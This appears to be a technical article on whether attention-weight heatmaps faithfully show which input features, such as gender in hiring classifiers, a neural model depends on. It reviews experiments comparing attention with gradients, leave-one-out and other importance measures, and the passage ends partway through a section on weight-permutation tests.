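# Whether attention weights show which features a neural model depends on

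## Attention weights, heatmaps and dependence on a feature

Many neural networks, especially those that process language, use attention to combine information from different parts of an input. For each combination, the network computes attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Each input position has one weight, which sets how much of that position's vector goes into the result. Since each weight belongs to a word, an image region or a table column, developers can shade the input by weight to make a heatmap. People often take the dark parts of a heatmap to be the reasons for the model's output.

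That reading matters most where a decision is not supposed to rest on a sensitive feature, such as gender, age or ethnicity. Suppose a developer shows an auditor a heatmap from a model that ranks job applicants from short biographies. The words about skills are dark and "she" has no shading, so the developer concludes that the model ignores gender. The model may ignore gender, but the weights alone cannot establish this, because of what an attention layer computes.

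### One attention layer over a recurrent network

The simplest case is a text classifier with a single attention layer, the kind of model over which researchers began in 2019 to dispute the value of heatmaps. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe its steps. The model replaces each of the $T$ words with a vector, and an encoder turns these into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one per position. Their main encoder is a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that runs through the text once from each end and carries a running memory as it goes. A scoring function $\phi$ then compares each hidden state with a query vector $Q$, which in a question-answering system would encode the question:

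$$\phi(h_t, Q) = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$$

This is additive attention, and training sets the values of $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$. A common alternative takes the dot product of $h_t$ and $Q$ and divides it by the square root of their dimension. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, an overview of the dispute, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) note that the two forms generally give the same results.

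The softmax function turns the scores into weights, the weights mix the hidden states into one vector, and a final layer with learned parameters $\theta$ turns that vector into a prediction:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp \phi(h_t, Q)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp \phi(h_s, Q)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

For a yes-or-no decision, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

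For example, the words in "She repairs engines" might have scores of 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights $\alpha_t$ of 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. A heatmap of this model shades each word by its weight, so "engines" is dark and "She" is almost white.

Softmax never produces an exact zero, so even the palest tokens (words or pieces of words) in a heatmap receive some attention. In long texts, the colour scale can hide a good deal of it. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) audited an occupation classifier with an attention layer of this type, using data in which the median biography had 72 tokens. If attention were spread equally over 72 tokens, each would receive about 0.014, which most displays would render as blank.

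A more serious problem is that the heatmap shades words, while the weights multiply hidden states. The BiLSTM computed the hidden state at "engines" from the whole sentence, including "She", so the weight of 0.844 on that position applies to whatever the encoder stored there, which may include information about other words.

### Self-attention in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. It drops the recurrent network and lets every position draw directly on the others. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value vector. To update position $i$, the model compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$, applies softmax, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

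$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in each query and key vector. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the dot products can grow so large that the gradient through the softmax almost vanishes during training. Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives the formula's usual compact form, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

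A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs and projects them into a single vector per position, and a residual connection adds the position's old vector to the new one. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the process on the result. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

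One prediction therefore involves many weights. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six layers of eight heads. For an input of 20 tokens, each head has a table of 20 by 20 weights, or 19,200 weights across all the heads. No heatmap over words shows them all. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes visualisation tools that plot one head at a time. Other tools average over heads, or over heads and layers, and many keep only one row of the table, the weights used at the position from which the model makes its prediction. For a classifier, this position is often a special token at the start of the input, and for a text generator it is the last token so far.

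An auditor who receives a heatmap of a transformer should find out which heads and layers it shows and whether it averages their weights. Two heatmaps of the same model on the same input can look different, and an average may hide a single head that puts nearly all its weight on "she". After the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so a weight in the fifth layer on the position of "engines" is a weight on that mixture. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a technical overview, accordingly describes attention patterns as hardest to interpret in the deeper layers.

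### What it means for a model to depend on a feature

A model depends on a feature if changing that feature alone, with the rest of the input fixed, changes its output. Write the input as $(s, r)$, where $s$ is the sensitive feature and $r$ is everything else. The model $f$ depends on $s$ if there are two values $s$ and $s'$ and some $r$ for which

$$f(s, r) \neq f(s', r)$$

The definition concerns an intervention by the auditor on the input. One pair of inputs with different outputs proves dependence. To prove its absence, the auditor would have to know that no such pair exists.

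In practice people allow a tolerance. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, require that $|f(x) - f(x')| \leq \epsilon$ for every text $x$ and every copy $x'$ in which another identity term replaces the original one. A toxicity classifier they examined failed badly, giving "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares scores or decisions. A swap that moves a score from 0.61 to 0.58 shows dependence by the definition above, but it changes no decision if the threshold is 0.5. The Unfairness Score in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) would not detect this dependence, because it counts only the people whose predicted label would change.

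Dependence, as defined here, concerns only how the model responds to its input, so an auditor can test it without a theory of how gender affects a person's life. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead compares the actual world with one in which the person had belonged to a different group. There, the applicant might have gone to a different school and held different jobs, which would change many fields of the form.

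A feature can be present inside a model without the model depending on it, though people often confuse the two. Researchers test for presence with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a feature from the model's internal vectors. Suppose the last internal vector holds two numbers, years of experience $a$ and gender $g$, and the model outputs $2a + 0g$. A probe recovers gender perfectly, but changing $g$ has no effect on the output.

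A trained network can encode a feature that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe could tell past from present in one BiLSTM's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The same network scored 82.9% after training on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors. In a further comparison, on the full training data, the probe's accuracy on this network fell from about 82% to 61% when the word vectors started out random. The experiment shows that the models did not need tense, though not that changing the tense would never alter an output.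 This is enough to show that we cannot infer that a network uses a feature just because the feature is present in its vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that such information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later part of the network.

A difference in outcomes between groups also doesn't prove that a model depends on group membership. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a moving company whose hiring model takes gender and the ability to lift heavy weights as inputs, among others. Men in the applicant pool can lift more on average, and the model approves only 20% of the women. If an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. If the analyst randomizes the women's lifting ability instead,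 the number rises. The model's decisions differ by gender because lifting ability does, and the model doesn't use the gender entry.

Conversely, a model can depend on gender in every case and still approve men and women at the same overall rate, which the fairness literature calls demographic parity. For example, it could add a point for women in one department and subtract a point for women in another of equal size. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) constructs predictors that satisfy demographic parity and still treat individuals differently because of their group.

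Lifting ability in the moving-company example is a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a sensitive one. Whether an employer may use it is a legal and moral question, and Datta and colleagues mention that a defence of business necessity could apply. A model can depend strongly on proxies for gender without depending on the gender entry itself, and deleting the entry does not remove that dependence. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for instance, found that their classifier's accuracy differed between men and women even after they had removed names and pronouns.

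### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap offered as the reason for a prediction is an explanation, and explanations can be good in two unrelated ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jain and Wallace show a heatmap of a scathing film review with the word "waste" in dark shading. It is highly plausible because a human reader would have picked the same word, but that doesn't show that it is faithful.

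Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of whether an explanation is faithful should not rely on human judgements of its quality or on how well users perform with it. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these heatmaps because they would learn to distrust outputs whose heatmaps highlighted punctuation, even though the heatmaps would be unrelated to how the model reached its outputs.

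In their view, the worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to someone, such as a judge, who takes it for the model's actual reasoning. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender from its users.

Jacovi and Goldberg also note that tests of heatmaps tend to assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, though they don't endorse this assumption. A heatmap gives each word one number, so it can't show that the meaning of "not bad" comes from the two words together rather than from the sum of their separate contributions. They conclude that every method will fail an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree. A heatmap might be faithful enough for one model on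 one task, or for one region of inputs, and useless elsewhere.

### Two claims that a heatmap may have to support

People take a word's high weight in a heatmap as evidence that the model used the word, and a low weight as evidence that it did not. The film review example suggests the first claim, and the developer in the hiring example needs the second. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate test for each: erasing the parts that the explanation ranks highest should change the decision, and erasing those it ranks lowest should not.

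Both claims can fail in the single-layer model. Suppose "She" has a weight of 0.9, but $\theta \cdot h_1$ is zero whether the word is "She" or "He". If swapping the words does not change the scores or the other hidden states, the output stays the same, so the model does not depend on the word despite its high weight.

To check the low-weight claim, we can return to "She repairs engines" and its weights of 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. Suppose the products $\theta \cdot h_t$ are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The weighted sum is then 0.905, which $\sigma$ turns into a score of 0.71. Suppose also that changing "She" to "He" affects only the hidden state at "engines", raising its product from 1.0 to 2.0. The score becomes 0.85. The applicant's gender has moved the score by 0.14, although the two heatmaps are identical and leave the pronoun nearly white. These numbers are invented, so they show only that the architecture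 permits such a case. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained models behave this way.

The two claims also differ in how much evidence they need. Changing the word and seeing the output change is enough to support the high-weight claim for one prediction. The low-weight claim, in the form the developer wants, covers every applicant, while a heatmap describes a single prediction. Bibal and colleagues call explanations of single decisions local and explanations of a model's general behaviour global, and they place most uses of attention in the local group. Even a thousand heatmaps in which the pronouns are white would show only where the weight fell in those predictions.

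Erasing the pronoun can also mislead. A biography may contain "she", "her" and a first name, and if any one of them is enough for the model to detect gender, deleting just one changes nothing. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem for the internal components of a network. When two components do the same job, removing one has a large effect only if the other is removed too. Gender is a feature of the whole text, while an attention weight applies to a single position, so a test for dependence on gender has to change every mention of it at once.

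The low-weight claim acquires a further use when developers build it into training. A regulariser is a term that they add to the training loss $J$ in order to discourage some property, with a number $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$J + \lambda R$$

In one of Garg and colleagues' methods, $R$ is the average gap between the model's raw scores for a text and for its swapped copies, so the penalty directly targets dependence. An attention regulariser instead computes $R$ from the attention weights, for example as the total weight on gendered words. Training can reduce that total by moving weight off the pronouns while hidden states elsewhere still carry gender, as the hidden state at "engines" did.

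## Comparing attention weights with other measures of importance

A practitioner can first check a trained model's heatmaps by ranking the words of an input by attention, ranking them again by another measure of importance, and measuring how well the two rankings agree. Jain and Wallace ran this check on seven text classification tasks and several question answering and inference tasks.

### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

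They used two other measures. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the word's entry in the input changes very slightly. Leave-one-out deletes the word, runs the whole model again and records the change in output. For the word at position $t$:

$$g_t = \left| \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} \right|, \qquad \Delta \hat{y}_t = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x_{-t}),\, \hat{y}(x)\big)$$

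Here $x_{-t}$ is the text without the word, and TVD (total variation distance) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, TVD equals the absolute change in either class's probability.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so their gradients omit any effect a word has on the output by changing the weights on other words. Leave-one-out includes this effect because the model computes new weights for the shortened text.

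For each text, they then calculated Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of words is concordant if both rankings put the same word higher, and discordant if they don't. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ words,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Here is an invented example with five words:

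| Word | Attention weight | Change when deleted |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| quickly | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| repairs | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| diesel | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| engines | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Five words make ten pairs. The order of "She" relative to "quickly", "repairs" and "diesel" differs between the two rankings, and the other seven pairs are in the same order, so $\tau = (7-3)/10 = 0.4$. "Engines" is first in both rankings. But "She", the word that matters in a gender audit, is last by attention although deleting it has the second-largest effect.

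The BiLSTM's average $\tau$ was about this size on most of the classification sets. The table shows Jain and Wallace's means, with a range where the mean differed between predicted classes or tasks.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
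| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI (three synthetic question tasks) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
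| SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A $\tau$ of 0.08 means the two rankings agree on about 54% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. On SST, the standard deviation of $\tau$ across texts was about 0.2, so an auditor can't assume that a given heatmap has the average level of agreement. On the hospital notes, the correlation was statistically significant in every text, but the notes average around 2,000 tokens, and at that length even a weak correlation is significant.

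In a well-known reply to this work, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) dispute the experiments that replaced the attention weights with permuted or adversarial ones, but they call the correlation experiments "convincing" and don't challenge them. One of their results helps explain the lowest row of the table. When they forced the 20 Newsgroups model to weight every position equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Learned attention hardly mattered there, so it is less surprising that the weights were uninformative. But this can't be the whole explanation, because equal weights also barely lowered F1 on AG News (from 0.964 to 0.960), where $\tau$ was around 0.4.

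### Why the encoder changes the result

The last column of the table comes from a model with a much simpler encoder. It passes each word's vector separately through one small layer, so the hidden state $h_t$ depends on word $t$ alone, not on the whole text as in a BiLSTM. To see why this matters, differentiate the single-layer model's output with the attention weights held fixed:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_{s} \alpha_s \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

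The slope $\sigma'$ is the same for every word, so it can't affect the ranking. With the averaging encoder, only the term $s = t$ is left, and the gradient is proportional to $\alpha_t$ times $\theta \cdot \partial h_t / \partial x_t$. Because the attention weight is one of these two factors, the two rankings tend to agree. With the BiLSTM, all the terms remain, so a word with a tiny weight can have a large gradient if it altered the hidden state at a heavily weighted position, as "She" did at "engines".

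Something similar holds for leave-one-out. If we delete word $t$ from the averaging model, the other hidden states and their scores don't change. Softmax rescales the remaining weights, and the mixed vector moves by

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(h_\alpha - h_t)$$

Jain and Wallace found that the correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out importance scores was, on average, about 0.375 higher with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM.

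Jain and Wallace's explanation, that the hidden states mix words, is a hypothesis, but other evidence fits it. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports only a modest correlation between attention and gradients for a BiLSTM, and a higher one for a model that projects each word separately. A developer who wants readable heatmaps could therefore choose the simpler encoder. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, it performed only slightly worse on classification but markedly worse on question answering.

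### Removing attention weights until the decision changes

The comparison may count the encoder's effects against the attention layer. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, asking only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the layer's own inputs, the hidden states. They set chosen attention weights in trained classifiers to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran only the part of the model after the attention layer. The classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings on a five- or ten-point scale.

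The first test removed the single highest attention weight. This nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing another weight at random, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close, so attention weights carry some information about importance. But in the vast majority of cases, removing the highest weight left the model's decision unchanged, even in models that typically attended over ten or fewer sentences. One likely reason is that several sentences in an input may each be enough to support the same decision, as when several sentences in a question about sport each identify the topic.

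Next, they removed attention weights in ranked order, highest first, until the decision flipped. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, ranking by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and ranking by the product of gradient and weight. The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than the random order but did worse than the gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which it needed fewer outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1.

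This result is stronger evidence than a low correlation because it doesn't assume that gradients measure importance correctly. If removing four positions flips the decision, but removing positions in order of attention weight takes nine to flip it, then those four positions did not have the highest attention weights, regardless of the method used to find them.

The results also depended on the encoder. In models that ran a recurrent network over the full text and then attended over all its words, the decision often changed only after a very large fraction of the attention weights had been removed. Serrano and Smith conclude that the recurrent network spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states. When they replaced it with a convolutional encoder, which combines each word only with nearby words, decisions changed after far fewer weights were removed. With no encoder,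 decisions changed after even fewer removals, and attention ranked positions by importance about as well as gradients did, or better.

These findings especially weaken the claim that features with low attention weights matter little. In the recurrent models, positions with low weights often held enough evidence to sustain the decision by themselves. However, the tests covered only text classification and each model's final attention layer, and the researchers excluded texts whose decision never flipped.

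### Words that push against the prediction

The comparisons so far concern the size of a word's effect. A heatmap reader usually also assumes a direction, taking a dark word as a reason for the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested this assumption. They took the input element $x^*$ to which an explanation gave the largest weight in absolute value, removed it, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

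$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

The explanation fails if its weight and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention heatmap fails whenever removing the element with the most attention makes the model more confident. To limit the influence of any one removal method, the test averages over three: deleting the element, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

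Raw attention failed on 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for AG News and 40% for VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced the failure rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Much of the improvement came from the gradient's sign. When Liu and colleagues kept only the sign, the rates were 16%, 18% and 27%. They also found that four existing tests of explanations, which measure the size of effects over many elements, gave similar scores whether or not the explanation gave the wrong direction for the top element's effect.

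A failure of this kind doesn't mean that the model ignored the element. If removing the element raises the model's confidence, the element affects the output. Dark shading on "she" in a hiring audit therefore doesn't show whether the model used the word against the applicant, in her favour, or hardly at all.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show mathematically where the direction goes missing. They analysed a classifier with one layer of self-attention, whose heads feed directly into a linear output layer. With a single head, the gradient with respect to the vector $e_t$ of the word at position $t$ is

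$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^\top q$$

where $W_\ell$ is the output layer, $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce value vectors and keys, $q$ is the query at the position used for classification, and $d$ is the length of the keys. The first term is the word's effect through its own value vector. The second is its effect through changing the attention weights, the route that Jain and Wallace's frozen gradients leave out. The weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms, which explains why attention and gradients correlate to some extent in such a model. The direction of the effect depends on the other factors, and a heatmap contains none of them.

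They did the same for LIME, a widely used method that deletes many random sets of words from a text and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its importance. For a long text in which no word repeats, the coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell \left( \alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t} \right)$$

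where $h$ marks the placeholder that LIME puts in place of a deleted word. If $W_\ell v_t$ is zero, the word's attention weight has no influence on the coefficient, however large the weight is. If $W_\ell v_t$ is negative, more attention to the word pushes the coefficient down. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful information than attention weights alone. Their model has no residual connections and only one layer, so the formulas don't transfer directly to deep transformers, where further layers come between the weights and the output.

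### Whether the other measures are a fair yardstick

A low correlation with another measure of importance is evidence against attention only if that other measure is good. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, go further and argue that correlation, whether high or low, cannot show whether attention is faithful.

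Kendall's $\tau$ is part of the difficulty because it counts every pair of words equally. In the five-word example, the disagreement concerned an important word. Suppose instead that both rankings put "engines" first and "repairs" second but ordered the other three words in opposite ways. Three pairs would still be discordant and $\tau$ would still be 0.4, but if those three words had almost no effect, the heatmap would be adequate. In a review of 180 words, most pairs consist of words that hardly matter.

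Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem and give two replies. First, irrelevant words should also add noise to the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on every dataset except SNLI these two measures agreed considerably more than attention agreed with leave-one-out. Second, noise can't easily explain why the correlations are so much higher with the averaging encoder on the same texts. These replies show that noise is not the only cause of the low correlations, but they don't establish how much of the disagreement concerns words that matter. Attention may still agree well with the other measures about the top few words.

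The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out also may not hold for transformers. Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every token, so You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, measured how well methods that need less computation approximate it for BERT, a transformer used for text classification. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, had a correlation with leave-one-out of −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB. (These are Pearson correlations of the scores, so they aren't directly comparable with $\tau$.) Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of successive layers together, had correlations of 0.08 and 0.04.

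The best approximations came from relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and works backwards one layer at a time to divide it among the inputs. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the value vectors. Its correlations were 0.52 and 0.26. Another variant, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the weights, and its correlations were 0.22 and 0.25. You et al. use the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ to explain part of AttnLRP's weakness. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. Leave-one-out doesn't depend on the order, because setting any one of the numbers to zero changes the output by 24.

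But the three changes of 24 add up to 72, three times the output, so leave-one-out scores cannot be shares of a total. They can also be too small where several words carry the same information, like the pronouns and first name in a biography. The same experiments on BERT suggest this weakness. You and colleagues also deleted words cumulatively, once from the top of each ranking and once from the bottom, and scored each method by how much more the prediction suffered when deletion started at the top. On IMDB, leave-one-out scored 3.14 and CP-LRP scored 6.75, so CP-LRP was a much better guide to the effect of deleting many words than leave-one-out, the measure it was supposed to approximate.

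Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that the difficulty goes beyond any particular measure. In an additive model, each word has a score and the output is a constant plus the sum of the scores:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

For the inputs "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect", an additive model's output grows by $w(\text{perfect})$ with each added word. In a transformer, the value vectors in the first layer are all identical and the attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average is the same for every length. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the output doesn't change either. A transformer can therefore match an additive model only when the output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

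The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that real transformers add to mark each token's place, which could in principle reveal the text's length. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to use them this way. They tested this by training unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts labeled by an additive rule, then giving them texts that repeated "perfect". The models' outputs stayed almost constant, while small fully connected networks learned the rule well.

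It follows that no list of one score per word, whether it comes from attention, LIME or leave-one-out, can predict in general what a transformer will do when several words disappear. This weakens the case against attention somewhat, because some disagreement between rankings is inevitable when each one compresses the model into a form that doesn't fit it. It gives no support to heatmaps, which have the same form. Leemann and colleagues propose two scores per word instead: a value $v$, which is the word's effect when it stands alone, and an importance $s$, which sets its influence relative to the other words:

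$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp s(t_i)}{\sum_j \exp s(t_j)}$$

Researchers fitted two scores for each token, its value and its importance, to the whole model's outputs rather than reading them off its attention weights. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a text, these scores predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily overrode it.

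A separate objection to leave-one-out is that a text with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme case. Suppose a developer trains a model to classify the sentiment of single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. The model never saw a lone mask token in training, so its output for one depends largely on its random initialization and the developer's settings. Each word's importance score is the difference between the model's output for that word and this arbitrary output.

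Hase and colleagues accept that the measured change is real. If deleting "she" changes an applicant's score, the trained model did respond to the deletion, even if the word had a low attention weight. They object that people expect an importance score to show what the model learned from data, and in such cases it shows something else. To address this, they also trained models on a copy of each text with at least half of its tokens removed. This made the models much more robust to deletions but lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets.

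Madsen and colleagues instead retrain the model after each round of removal. They mask the words that a measure ranks highest, train a new model on the masked texts, and check whether it performs worse than one trained on texts with random words masked. They recompute the ranking after every round so that once one of two interchangeable words has been masked, the other can move up. They tested the measures on Jain and Wallace's datasets, with the same type of BiLSTM and with a transformer, and found that none was consistently best. How faithful a measure was depended on the task and the model, so the evidence on attention is more mixed than the correlations suggest. An auditor can't use this method to check a single heatmap from the model in use, because it evaluates a measure over a whole dataset using retrained models.

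Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, combine these concerns in a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the predicted change in the model's raw output score and $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change, then

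$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \leq \xi$$

for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the kind of intervention in question. Gradients can fail on agreement, because the response to a tiny change need not match the effect of removing a word. Deletions fail on validity in an ordinary model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) likewise argues that importance measures based on blanking out words are valid only if developers have fine-tuned the model on masked inputs.

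Neither of Jain and Wallace's comparison measures is guaranteed to be faithful by this definition. Attention weights do worse, because a weight of 0.5 can't be used to predict the output score without a rule for converting one into the other. For a gender audit, replacing "she" with "he" is also more valid than deleting it, because the model will have seen many biographies with each pronoun and few with neither.

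## Testing whether a different heatmap gives the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also ran a test that needs no other measure of importance. They kept the text and the hidden states the same, replaced the attention weights, and checked whether the prediction changed.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a text has three words, and the products $\theta \cdot h_t$ in the single-layer model are 2, 2 and −1. We can call these the token scores. Two very different sets of weights then give the same total:

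$$0.8(2) + 0.1(2) + 0.1(-1) = 1.7, \qquad 0.1(2) + 0.8(2) + 0.1(-1) = 1.7$$

Both totals become a prediction of 0.85. One heatmap is dark on the first word and the other is dark on the second. The argument against attention runs as follows:

1. If a heatmap explains a prediction, the words with high weights are responsible for that prediction.
2. If those words are responsible, moving the weight to very different words should change the prediction.
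3. For many texts, very different weights leave the prediction almost unchanged.
4. So the original heatmap does not explain the prediction.

In Jain and Wallace's example, a film review, the original attention weights are highest on "waste" and an alternative set is highest on "was". With either set, the model gives a 0.01 probability that the review is positive. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for that prediction.

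Experiments can test premise 3, but premise 2 is open to doubt even in the three-word example. In the model with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), if the other token scores stay the same, deleting the first word changes the remaining weights to 0.5 and 0.5 and lowers the total from 1.7 to 0.5. Deleting the second word lowers it only to 1.67. The first word therefore matters much more, as the heatmap suggests. In a model with weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the second word matters more, so that model's heatmap is also right.

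The replacement test shows whether the output depends on the attention weights. An auditor usually wants to know whether the output depends on a particular word, and it can depend on one but not the other, as it does here. Where premise 3 holds, the test does rule out the claim that the model reached its prediction because of where its attention fell.

### Shuffling the weights and searching for distant ones

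To test premise 3, Jain and Wallace needed one distance for predictions and another for heatmaps. For predictions they used total variation distance (TVD), as in their leave-one-out experiment. For heatmaps they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two, $\bar\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha)$$

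Here $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln (p_t/q_t)$. The JSD is 0 when the weights are identical and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when they fall on entirely different words. The two heatmaps in the three-word example have a JSD of 0.31.

In the simpler procedure, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's learned weights among its positions 100 times, recomputed the prediction each time from the same hidden states, and recorded the median change. In the film review, the median change was 0.006. In many texts, shuffling made little difference even though one word had a large weight.

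The other procedure searches for the most distant heatmap that the prediction will tolerate:

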